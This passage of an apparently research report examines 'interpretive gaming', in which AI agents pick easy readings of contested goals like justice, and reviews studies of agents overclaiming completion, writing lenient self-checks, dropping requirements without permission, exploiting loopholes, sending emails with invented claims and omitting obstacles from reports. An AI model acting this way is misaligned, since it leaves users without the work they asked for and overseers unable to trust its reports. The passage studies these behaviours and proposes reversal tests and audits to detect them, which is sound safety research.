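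In many unfaithful claims, the agent has achieved something real but less than it reports. One agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the reader scrolls, when it had built a "Load more" button. Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. The housing agent similarly reported a just allocation when it had only a rulebook that names no group.

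Success is easy to claim, which explains why an agent would report it but not why the agent would bother with a narrow reading. If nobody checks, the housing agent could change nothing and still report that the allocation is just. A narrow reading becomes useful when somebody might check, because the agent can point to a defensible sense in which its claim is true. Developers who train agents to claim only what their records support could therefore reduce overclaiming but also make narrow readings more attractive, though none of these studies tested this.

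### Poor judgment of its own work

An agent may also stop early because it thinks it has finished. The research organization Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

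A model that prefers its own weaker work is misjudging itself, while one that only falls short of a standard may not be. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce models' bias toward their own work and could make it worse.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can produce a bad self-check. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, using directions and requirements that scientists had fully specified. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included only one of the settings. It then based its completion check on that program's list of experiments instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 experiments complete,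 although four of the planned ones had never run.

An agent could make the same mistake about justice. Suppose the housing agent deletes the group rules, then tests whether the rulebook is just by searching it for group rules. The rulebook will pass, and nothing will prompt the agent to notice that the points for years of residence put refugees last.

Lee and colleagues inspected the logs of 64 runs by hand and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. None of the 135 follow-up papers met all the requirements, and 68 falsely claimed that work had been completed. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded the papers and gave the best scores to those written by the same model. It could have been biased toward its own work, but that would not explain why no paper met all the requirements.

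In 21 of the 64 runs, the agent replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective, without permission. Of the behavior in these studies, this most resembles an agent narrowing its own goal. Lee and colleagues note that such changes can be reasonable in research. But their agents departed from requirements that the scientists had written down, and the housing agent had no written requirements.

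Agents can often tell that their work is incomplete, but they either do not check or do not act on what they find. Greenblatt found that when he asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. In 34 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues inspected, the agent recognized that it had not met a requirement and carried on without fixing the problem. Poor judgment alone does not explain this, because it should also lead agents to sometimes call finished work unfinished, and asking them to look again should make little difference.

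That question works less well for contested goals. If the office asks the housing agent whether the allocation is really just, the agent can answer yes on one conception of justice and no on another. It would be more useful to ask who is worse off under the new rules and on which conceptions the rules are unjust.

Like the lending agent that mistook the legal meaning of fairness, an agent that misjudges its work is gaming its goal only if the mistake depends on how hard it would be to do more. For example, it might check its work carefully when doing more would be easy and leniently when doing more would be hard.

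### Reluctance to take sides

A model trained to avoid taking political sides may choose formal equality as the least objectionable reading, because rules that ignore groups look neutral. None of the studies above tested this hypothesis. A model might also treat its default view of fairness as the neutral one.

If the hypothesis is right, the agent's reading should depend on how controversial each option is, not on how much work it takes. A cautious agent would still choose formal equality even if it were slow and expensive. But if the office mentioned that the city's voters had just approved extra points for disabled applicants, the same agent might keep those points. It might also ask the office or present several readings to avoid making the choice alone.

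Caution does not explain the housing agent's conduct very well. Taking points away from disabled applicants is likely to provoke complaints, so a cautious agent might have removed only the clause on unmarried couples, or left the rulebook as it was. Caution is a more plausible explanation when an agent writes a policy from scratch, because a rule that mentions no group may then attract the least criticism.

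An agent that does extra work to avoid controversy does not meet the condition about cost, so it is not engaging in interpretive gaming. The distinction is less clear if the agent avoids controversy because complaints would mean more work or a worse score, since criticism then counts as a cost.

### Limited means

Sometimes an agent does little because it isn't able to do more. In the AI Village, models from several companies pursue open-ended goals together, each with its own computer and internet access. On October 20, 2025, an organizer gave the agents the goal described in AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). The agents built a benefits screener, a web page that helps people see which government programs they may qualify for. One version covered six countries and more than 15 programs.

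The agents then prepared a Reddit campaign to publicize the screener, but Reddit's network security blocked them and no human helper arrived to post for them. They emailed more than 50 organizations instead. The charity Heifer International politely declined, and nobody else sent a substantive reply. On the last day the agents tried to correct an indentation error in one file but could not upload the change.

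A benefits screener addresses only a small part of global poverty, because it can help only people whose governments offer benefits and who hear about the screener. The goal had shrunk to what the agents could build and publicize in under two weeks, but obstacles caused much of this, and the agents kept looking for ways around them. The instruction to reduce poverty "as much as you can" also allowed for limited means. It didn't specify how much reduction would be enough, so the agents had no natural point at which to claim completion.

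This would be interpretive gaming only if the agents had decided that reducing poverty meant publishing a screener, because a screener was easy to publish, and had then reported that they had met the goal. AI Digest's summary does not describe them doing this, and it concludes that they had no real-world impact. However, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, and AI Digest warns that it might contain inaccuracies.

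The project's own review of 2025, on the AI Village blog, reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails while working on the poverty goal and on promoting a game. Only dozens got through, because the rest went to addresses that did not exist. Most of the emails contained invented claims about partnerships with aid organizations or about how many people had adopted the game. These claims were false however one defines poverty.

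One way to tell whether agents lacked the means or were gaming the goal is to let them post on Reddit or call on a human helper, then see whether they take up the larger task. Agents that had settled for the screener because it was easy still would not. The organizers did not run this comparison, and they describe the project as showing that certain behaviors can happen, not how often or why. They observed that even the later agents of 2025 often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks, so better access might not have been enough.

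Two other goals from the project were more open to interpretation. One was to perform acts of kindness over the holidays, and the agents decided to send thank-you emails, respond to viewers' requests and provide technical support. Some recipients considered the unsolicited thank-you emails spam. Thanking strangers is a narrow reading of kindness, but it is also one of the few kind acts an agent can perform from a computer, so the agents' limited options could also explain the choice.

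Gemini 3 Pro pursued "inbox zero", the practice of keeping an email inbox empty, by archiving every message at once. This met the literal meaning of the phrase, although many people who use it also mean dealing with the messages. Since Gemini could archive its mail, it could presumably open it too. It may have chosen the literal reading because it was quick, or it may have thought that this was what the phrase meant. To find out, someone would have to give it an inbox with only a few messages and see whether it read them.

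## What experiments show about the readings models choose

To find out whether a model chose a reading because it was easy to satisfy, experimenters can measure which reading it favors when the choice has no consequences, and whether it switches when another reading becomes easier. Only the second measurement tests directly for interpretive gaming, because a model that reads "just" as formal equality no matter how hard that is to achieve may simply have a default reading.

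Nobody appears to have tested whether an agent changes its reading of a word like "justice" or "liberation" when the consequences change. Experiments on changing readings use plainer words, such as "some" and "or". Those on justice and fairness mostly measure default readings.

### A request for some rings

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Jio Choi and colleagues, August 2025) starts with a simple case. The researchers told a model that it had, for example, 100 gold rings, and that it had to keep as many as possible but give rings when someone requested them. A user then asked for "some" rings. Giving one ring arguably complies, but people who ask for some rings usually want more than one.

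To check whether models knew this, the researchers asked them separately, without any instruction to keep the objects, whether the user wanted one object or more than one. The large models always answered "more than one". The only models that made mistakes were Llama-3.1-8B and the two smallest models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave one, even when it had 10,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, the Qwen 2.5 models and the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 generally gave more than one, and most of them gave more when they had more objects.

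The researchers had expected models to give up cheap objects more readily than expensive ones, but price had no clear effect on any model. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that gives one object regardless of its price could be exploiting a loophole or could just have a fixed, literal way of carrying out requests. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because in every version the model had something to gain by keeping the objects.

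Some models read the word "some" literally without any incentive to do so. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models what a speaker means by a sentence like "Some boys play". Most listeners conclude that not all the boys play, although in strict logic the sentence is true even if they all do. Thinking longer before answering made the strict reading of "some", "or" or both more common in 30 of 40 open models and in GPT-5. Models often accepted the ordinary reading early in their reasoning and dropped it later. But thinking moved DeepSeek-V4 toward the ordinary reading of "some" and made several models better at understanding figurative language, so it does not make models interpret language more literally in general.

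The earlier results probably do not come from models reading "some" in its strict logical sense of "at least one", which could lead a model to hand over one ring without looking for a loophole. The models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 reason at length and mostly gave more than one object, while Llama-3.1-70B, which has no such training, mostly gave one.

### Reversing the payoffs

Choi and colleagues ran a better test with a card game. In one example, a card earns 10 points if it "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The player draws a black, heart-shaped card with an H on it. The card earns 10 points if the H is enough by itself, but 90 if the card must also be diamond-shaped.

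Every problem had a twin with the two payoffs swapped, so a player who always read the rule the same way would do well on one and badly on the other. The researchers converted each outcome *o* into a score,

100 × (*o* − lower payoff) / (higher payoff − lower payoff).

A model scores 50 on average if it never changes its reading or if it picks readings at random, and 100 if it always switches to the reading that pays more. The tax problems had the same structure, but the model was supposed to pay as little as possible, so always switching to the reading with the lower tax would give a score of 0.

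| Model | Objects given when asked for "some" | Card game score | Tax score | How often it said the government would prefer the higher tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | More than one | 69.8 | 39.2 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | One | 59.7 | 43.4 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | More than one | 55.3 | 43.9 | 39% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | More than one | 54.0 | 31.2 | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Usually one | 51.4 | 42.1 | 7% |
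| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | More than one | 49.7 | 49.4 | 74% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | More than one | 47.3 | 37.0 | 73% |

In the card game, only the first four models in the table scored significantly above 50. Claude's 69.8 is what a model would score if it switched readings in about 40% of the pairs and kept the same reading in the rest. In one example of its reasoning, Claude first chose the reading of the rule that earned 10 points. It then recalled that it had to get as many points as possible, listed both readings, and argued for the one that earned 90.

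Llama-3.1-70B usually gave away a single object, but its card game score was not significantly different from 50. Claude shared its objects but switched readings more than any other model in the card game. Reading "some" as a single object is therefore poor evidence that a model will change its reading when the payoffs change.

The tax results look stronger, but they are confounded by models' beliefs about what the government wants. When the researchers asked whether the government would prefer the client to pay more or less, many models answered "less". Some gave the reason that high rates encourage tax avoidance or shrink the economy. A model with this belief may choose the lower tax because it expects everyone to prefer that choice. Qwen-2.5-72B had the lowest tax score of any model and almost never answered "more". But Qwen-2.5-14B usually answered "more" and still scored 37, so this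 belief cannot explain all the results.

Only the request for "some" shows that models knew the intended reading and ignored it. The check in the card game showed that large models recognized that an opponent would want the player to get fewer points, but an opponent's wishes do not determine what the rule means.

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the competing goal by telling models to keep as many objects or get as many points as possible. A model that obeyed was arguably doing what one principal wanted at another's expense. The results show that some models can find a convenient reading and switch to it on request, but not that a model would do so to save itself work.

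### Loopholes in people

People exploit loopholes too, and children do it often enough that psychologists have studied them closely. For a 2025 study in *Cognition*, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues wrote 36 short stories in which someone makes an ambiguous request. In one, a worker who is asked to put some paper in the printer can fill it, refuse, or add a single sheet. Each story has versions in which the request comes from a superior, an equal or a subordinate.

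According to Choi and colleagues, psychologists found that people's use of loopholes depends on their relationship with the person asking. For example, a worker might fill the printer for a boss, who could punish a trick, but simply refuse a subordinate. People who use a loophole generally know they are doing it, and know that others will think less of them than if they had complied.

Choi and colleagues gave models the same stories and asked what they would do. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had given away one object, also tended to choose loopholes more often. The models that imitate DeepSeek-R1, which had mostly been generous with their objects, now chose the loophole part of the time. One reasoned that adding two sheets of paper did not really comply but helped avoid using paper. The multiple-choice format may have prompted this, since it listed the loophole as an option.

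No model's choices depended consistently on who was asking. This may be because each story was a single exchange in which nobody reacted to the answer. An agent whose answers a grader has rewarded or penalized many times over months of training might behave differently.

The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025, and no repeat with the models of 2026 appears to exist.

### Incentives in ordinary work

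Later research has moved from word games to business decisions. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models in the role of a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer. Each model read a document with an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring explanation from a company expert. In one document, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they remained below the regulator's reporting threshold.

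In some trials, the instructions included an extra paragraph saying that the main objective was to maximize profit. The instructions warned equally against raising routine matters and missing serious ones. Across 3,600 trials, the extra paragraph increased the share of responses that accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Models also rated the same risks as less severe, which suggests that the objective affected both how they assessed the evidence and how they acted on it.

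In a follow-up with four models, a profit-only objective raised acceptance by 8.3 points, while a safety-only objective raised it by only 0.6. The paper concludes that the direction of the objective matters. But telling models to use sound business judgment raised acceptance by 7.2 points. Much of the effect may therefore come from asking a model to think like a manager. Three of the original eight models, from Alibaba, Google and Anthropic, hardly changed.

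This is closer to the housing agent's situation, because competent people can disagree about which risks a board needs to hear about. But the profit belonged to the company, which had asked for it, so it was part of *m*, this report's notation for how well a reading describes what the principal wants. Accepting the reassurance did not save any of the models work.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model in 72 simulated environments governed by written regulations, rewarding it for plans that scored well. They did not tell the model to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, their system added a rule to close it, and training continued. In 32 environments based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that authorities had since closed. Before this training, the model found about 54% when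 it produced the same number of plans.

When a loophole was closed, the trained model found others. Closing a loophole resembles making one reading of a goal harder to satisfy. But the model's plans complied with the wording of a regulation while defeating its purpose, so they are ordinary specification gaming unless informed people would defend the loophole as a reading of the regulation.

*Outraged AI* (2025) compared 4,068 simulated agents with 1,159 adults in a game where an observer could pay to punish unfair behavior. The models' punishment was almost all-or-nothing and less sensitive to price than people's, which suggests that their commitment to fairness depended little on cost. However, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were more sensitive to price than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. All four models are now old, and the price was game money, so it is hard to say how a current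 agent would respond to hours of extra work.

### Equality and equity

None of these experiments shows which conception of justice a model starts from. *EVENS* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two conceptions close to formal and substantive equality. In the paper's terms, equality means that two people who differ in a trait such as race or disability receive the same, while equity means that the less advantaged person receives more. Legal experts collected 33 scenarios from court cases and news reports, covering 11 grounds of discrimination. The researchers used these to write 333 prompts that asked whether an outcome was fair.

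GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Kimi recognized equality as fair significantly more readily than equity. The fourth model, GLM-4-Flash, showed no significant difference, but it also tended to call biased outcomes fair, so it may have been answering yes regardless of the outcome. Chen and colleagues suggest that models identify equality more easily because it is simpler to describe and measure.

Formal equality may therefore have been the default for these models. But the prompts did not make them choose between conceptions, since a model could call both outcomes fair. The test for equity was also demanding, because in one of its two patterns the person who receives less appears to have the better record as well as the unearned advantage, and many people would call that unfair.

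The default reading also changed when the researchers supplied rules. GPT-4o recognized equity significantly more often after reading legal rules about equity, and a company's diversity policy had a similar effect. The other three models did not improve significantly with either. When the researchers supplied a company's rules about equality, those three models became more likely to accept biased outcomes as fair. A housing office's existing rulebook could likewise influence how an agent understands "just", even if nobody intends it to. All four models are several versions older than the current generation of agents, so the size of these effects today is unknown.

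### Models as judges

Legal scholars have found a similar tendency to follow rules. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment previously run with 31 US federal judges, about an appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the judges, while law students behaved like GPT-4o. The researchers also tried various prompts to make the model act more like a human judge, but none worked.

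*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, summarizes further results that Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. In cases about which jurisdiction's law applied, AI models followed the rules consistently and without error, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes. Posner thinks this may also be a weakness, since few people would want judges who decide like law students. He suggests that models learn the official account of the law from judicial opinions and have no access to the other things that influence judges.

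Following precedent is a large part of a judge's job, and it is far from obvious that justice requires leniency toward a likable war criminal, so a formalist judge is not necessarily avoiding a harder task. These experiments also asked models to decide legal cases, so they provide little evidence of what the same models would do if someone asked them for justice.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions in total. The cases set a legal rule against the circumstances of the people involved. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice. People balanced the two. Requiring models to give reasons made little difference.

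This counts against a general tendency toward narrow readings. A model with that tendency could have interpreted justice as applying the same rules to everyone, and so followed the law under either instruction. These models did something else when the instruction mentioned justice, and their decisions seem to have depended heavily on which of the two words the instruction used.

Some evidence points the other way. *AI and the Law*, a summary of Katz's research, describes experiments on contracts in which one party falls on hard times. People sometimes waived their rights or shared the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally right. So the same model can set rules aside for the sake of justice in one kind of case and equate justice with following the rules in another. The more generous decision didn't require more work in either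 case, so these results concern only what the model does by default.

### Stricter standards than people's

Models can also interpret the word "fair" more strictly than people do. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used scenarios that 150 people had already judged. In most of them, four pirates divide ten pieces of treasure, and the participant, as one of the pirates, says whether their share is acceptable or they would like to swap.

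The researchers chose divisions that met different formal standards. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. It is proportional if each of the *n* people receives at least 1/*n* of the total value, as they value the items. For example, one of four pirates who values the whole treasure at $236 would need a share worth at least $59. A weaker standard allows a smaller share if one more item would bring it up to that level. When people value a share by adding up the values of its items, every envy-free division is proportional, and every proportional division meets the weaker standard. The standards therefore differ in logical strength, as defined earlier in this report.

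Models ranked the standards in roughly the same order as people but were usually stricter. In one comparison, each share was either proportional or met one of two weaker standards. When participants could see only their own share, people accepted it 80% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 33% of the time. When they could see everyone's shares, the figures were 86% and 19%. One model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek, was about as lenient as people when it saw only its own share. GPT-5.6-Terra was among the stricter models, so the pattern isn't confined to old models.

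Most models accepted the weaker standards less readily than people did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models generally preferred whichever conception is easiest to satisfy. This result has a serious limitation as evidence about the housing agent, though, because the models were judging their own shares. A strict standard benefits someone claiming a share but makes more work for someone who has to produce a fair division. Most of the models also never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, although a substantial fraction of people did, so the models' strictness may be partly self-interest.

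In the reasoning of three models, the standard also usually depended on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, they often checked for proportionality or envy. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered what they would gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Han and colleagues left out need, merit and past disadvantage, which are what the councillors disagree about. An agent that had learned to value envy-freeness would still have to decide whether a wheelchair user's need for a step-free flat gives them a stronger claim.

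### How stable the readings are

A change of reading is evidence of gaming only if an incentive caused it, and models often change their answers for no good reason. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4 on 138 insurance disputes. One dispute was over whether a satellite navigation device counts as a car accessory. The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes" and "no". Slight changes in format could lead to very different conclusions, and the researchers warn that a party with a stake in the case could exploit this.

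Specifying a moral theory may not make a model's answers consistent either. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small models related questions from the standpoint of one ethical theory at a time, such as utilitarianism. The contradiction rate ranged from close to zero to 78% of comparisons. Some of these may not be real contradictions, because the questions raised slightly different moral tensions. The results also may not hold for large models.

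*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives an idea of how much rewording alone can change models' verdicts. Models had to decide whether responses complied with a safety policy. Moving an exception within the policy, without changing its meaning, changed 6% to 9% of the verdicts. Making a strict policy lenient changed 32% to 71%. To count as evidence of interpretive gaming, a change in readings would have to be clearly larger than the change harmless rewording produces.

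### The missing experiment

To test this directly, researchers could give an agent real work, a contested goal, and trade-offs they can vary. For example, they could build a copy of the housing office with a rulebook, applicant records and email, and tell the agent to make the allocation just.

In one version, the agent could delete every group rule by editing a single file, but it would have to read 300 scanned letters to learn what households need. In the other version, a database would list every household's needs, but the group rules would be scattered across 300 agreements that the agent had to amend one by one. Deleting the rules and learning the needs would both have to be feasible in each version. Otherwise, if the agent changed its reading between versions, that might only show that it couldn't act on the reading it preferred.

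An agent that sincerely believed in formal equality would adopt it in the same high share of runs whether it was easy or laborious to apply, while an agent that was avoiding work would adopt it more often when it was easy. If the shares were 70% in the easy version and 40% in the laborious one, with 100 runs of each, the difference would be 30 points with a standard error of about 7, too large to attribute to chance. Researchers would need several hundred runs of each version to establish a difference of 9 points. They would also need runs with a reworded but equivalent rulebook, to see how much the agent's readings vary with wording alone.

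Unlike the experiments with rings and profit mandates, this one should not tell the agent to economize, so that the only thing it could save is its own effort. A separate set of runs could add an instruction to finish in as few steps as possible. If the agent changed its reading only in those runs, it would be following the office's instruction, which is a different problem and easier to correct.

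The amount of work a reading requires can also be evidence about the office's policy, which is probably the hardest problem in the design. If an office has never recorded need in a usable form, an agent may reasonably infer that the office does not allocate flats by need. It would then have a good reason to choose formal equality in the first version. To rule this out, the researchers could tell the agent that the office had a database of needs until a server failed last week, and that only the original letters survive. In the other version, they could say that a software fault had split a single file of group rules into 300 documents.

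The researchers should judge the agent by how it applies the rulebook, not by what it says about justice. *Exploit or conform?* (2026), a study of how models respond to community norms, warns that a model's support for a norm is not reliable evidence that the model will act on it. The task also should not look like a test of fairness. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, found that models made harmful decisions 4.4 percentage points more often when they had to infer a person's demographic group than when the prompt stated it. The housing agent could likewise learn from the application itself, during other routine work, that an applicant is a refugee.

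Finally, the researchers would have to read the agent's reports and count a switch to the easier reading as interpretive gaming only if the agent did not disclose it there.

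## Whether it can be detected

An agent that sincerely pursues the goal and one that games it could give the housing office the same rulebook and the same report. An inspector could not then tell the agents apart, even by checking every line.

An investigator needs other evidence, such as further runs of the same task or a record of how the agent chose. The office could also take the choice away from the agent before it knows what the work involves. Nobody appears to have tried any of this on an agent with a contested political goal. The existing evidence comes from data analysis and software work, where people usually agree more about what counts as a good job.

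### Reversing the costs

The card game with swapped payoffs and the proposed housing experiment are both reversal tests. They change which reading of the goal is easier and check whether the agent's reading changes too. The figures below are invented to show what different agents might do in the housing experiment.

| Invented agent | Picks formal equality when it is easy | Picks formal equality when it is laborious | Difference |
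|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in formal equality | 96% | 95% | 1 point |
| Believes in allocation by need | 4% | 5% | −1 point |
| Avoids work | 92% | 8% | 84 points |
| Weighs merit and work | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

A sincere believer shows a difference close to zero. The believer in formal equality and the agent that avoids work are almost indistinguishable on the easy version alone, which is the version an office is most likely to see. Real agents' results would probably look more like the last row, because a model can respond differently to the same instruction across runs.

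A difference of zero does not prove that an agent ignores cost. Suppose an agent thinks that need is the better reading, by a margin in merit of *d*, and that formal equality costs it *e* less in the easy version. With *w* as the weight it gives to cost, it picks formal equality in that version only if *w* × *e* is greater than *d*. In the other version need is both better supported and cheaper, so the agent picks need. Its reading therefore changes only if

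*w* > *d*/*e*.

In the earlier example, the two conceptions had merits of 0.6 and 0.5 and required 10 and 2 units of work, so the threshold is 0.1/8, or 0.0125. An agent with a *w* of 0.01 would pass the test. If the difference in work were 20 instead of 8, the threshold would fall to 0.005 and the same agent would fail. Researchers should therefore use differences in work about as large as the agent will meet in real jobs. Much larger differences would also flag agents that have good reason to reconsider.

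The main objection to the reversal test is that a reasonable agent also considers what it can finish. A human housing officer with a week to spare and 300 unread letters might tidy the rulebook and leave the letters alone, and few people would call that evasion. If someone had already put the letters into a database, the same officer would have used it. The test gives the same result for this officer as for someone who avoids work.

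A reasonable officer would explain in their report that the group rules are gone, that a week was too short to read the letters, and that the new list therefore takes no account of need. This is why only undisclosed changes of reading count as gaming.

This reply is mostly right, but it depends on agents reporting their good reasons, and current agents often leave things out. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found both of those models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An agent may choose the quicker reading for a legitimate reason, such as a tight deadline set by the office, and then forget to mention it. The test would then classify the agent as gaming the goal even though it was trying to do what the office wanted.

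Such false positives could outnumber the real cases. Suppose 10 of 100 agents are gaming their goal, and the test catches 9 of them. Suppose also that 18 of the other 90 change their reading because of the office's deadline or budget and don't report it. The test then flags 27 agents, and two-thirds of them aren't gaming. If 16 of those 18 had explained the change, the test would flag 11 agents, and 9 of them would be gaming.

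The office could reduce the problem by telling agents to state which reading they used and what they could not do. This makes sense in real work, but it makes the test less informative, because an agent that discloses its choice when told to might still hide it when given no such instruction.

An agent's explanation can also be a pretext, and researchers can check for this by removing the obstacle it cites. If the agent blames the deadline, they can extend it by a month and run the job again. An agent that was short of time should now read the letters. Researchers can also vary the agent's workload while keeping the office's fee and delivery date the same, for instance by putting the needs of all 300 households in one file or in 300 separate files. The office would then have no reason to prefer a different reading of the goal in each version, so a switch by the agent would be harder to excuse.

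### Auditing the agent's choices

Offices usually have one run of a job and no copy of their systems to experiment with. An auditor could instead check whether each choice the agent made was defensible. Two 2026 studies of AI data analysts indicate how much such an audit can achieve when many choices are defensible.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four language models analyze three datasets, each for a different question: whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether Americans who watch more television news have policy views that fit their political ideology more closely. Of the 29 human teams that had already analyzed the soccer dataset, 20 found significant evidence of bias.

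The instructions described the hypothesis neutrally, as plausible, or as implausible. Some also pushed agents to find analyses that supported it within conventional practice, and others openly encouraged them to p-hack. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed between those told it was implausible and those encouraged to p-hack, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference by itself.

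An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs, or 67%. It rejected 57% of the runs by agents encouraged to p-hack and 53% of those by agents told to look for support, compared with 21% to 23% in the other groups. The audit therefore narrowed the gap between the groups but did not remove it. Some of the television news analyses that passed still found a positive effect, while others found a negative one.

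In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent read a short paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state or that it strengthens it, and an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. The agents were not encouraged to search for a result. The study covered four questions, with two opposing beliefs per question and 20 agents per belief. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report.

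The reports tended to agree with the assigned beliefs. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had studied the same data. Miao and colleagues also scrambled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare. A smaller gap remained, which must have come from the agents' choices.

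An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). In a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training passed 31 (78%), although the reviewers often disagreed about individual reports. The AI reviewer passed reports from the two sides at similar rates, so this audit could not narrow the gap between them by rejecting more reports from one side.

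The two audits may have performed differently because the auditors saw different material. Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor the whole transcript, which can reveal a search for a favorable result. Miao and colleagues gave their reviewers a summary of the final analysis, about as detailed as a published paper. But the agents rejected most often in the first study had also been told to search, and their search may have been cruder. Neither study tested these two explanations separately. An auditor who sees only the housing agent's rulebook and report is limited in the same way as Miao and colleagues' reviewers, and would probably pass both the sincere agent and the gaming one.

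The logs in the second study contain much more than the final reports. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew as they saw each analysis's results and decided what to try next, and it grew again when they picked one analysis to report.

Some choices, such as how to measure immigration, strongly affected the conclusion. An analyst can use stock, meaning all the immigrants living in a country, or flow, meaning those who arrive in a given period. With other choices held equal, using stocks cut the odds of a positive conclusion to about a ninth, while using flows multiplied them by about five. Agents with the pro-immigration belief were more likely to use flows and less likely to use stocks. Both measures are respectable, so an auditor who looked at only one agent would find nothing to object to.

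The slant in the agents' reasoning was also visible only by comparison. Two agents saw almost the same negative estimate from a simple analysis. The agent assigned the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent assigned the pro-immigration belief suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate, and added controls for them. A statistician could defend either response on its own.

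The office could find similar evidence in the housing agent's log. If the agent listed three tests of justice, worked out how many edits each would take, and kept the one with the fewest, the office would have good evidence that the agent chose its test based on the amount of work. An agent that thought of only one test would leave no such evidence, even if it stopped looking because that test seemed manageable.

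Researchers in both studies deliberately introduced the slant, which was toward a favored answer rather than an easy one. The studies show how well an audit can find selective choices, but not how often agents make them on their own.

### Fixing the conception beforehand

If an agent cannot be trusted to choose a reading once it knows how demanding each would be, somebody can settle the reading earlier. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, publishing their analysis plan before they see the results. Meding and Hagendorff likewise advise choosing a fairness measure in advance. In the housing case, the agent would write down its test of justice after reading the instruction but before opening the rulebook, and the office would keep a copy.

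The office can check the result against the written test. The test also allows an experiment in which researchers ask one group of agents to choose a conception from the instruction alone, and another group to choose after looking through the files. If 45% of the first group and 80% of the second picked formal equality, to take invented figures again, something in the files would have changed the second group's choices. It might have been how easy the deletions were or a legitimate clue to the office's policy, so researchers would still need the reversal test to tell which.

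An agent can also guess, without opening a file, how much work each conception of equality would take. Searching a rulebook for the names of groups is easy almost everywhere, so an agent that has revised rulebooks before, or learned in training what such jobs involve, could commit itself to formal equality in advance because it means less work. Letting a second agent choose helps little if both had the same training. It is safer to let a person who does not have to do the work choose, although a council that is short of money has its own reasons to prefer a conception that is cheap to carry out.

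The commitment also has to be detailed. Bertran and colleagues told every agent in advance exactly which quantity to estimate, and the agents still disagreed widely. Miao and colleagues did the same, and the gap between opposing beliefs barely changed. Agents could still choose which people to include, what to control for and which statistical model to use.

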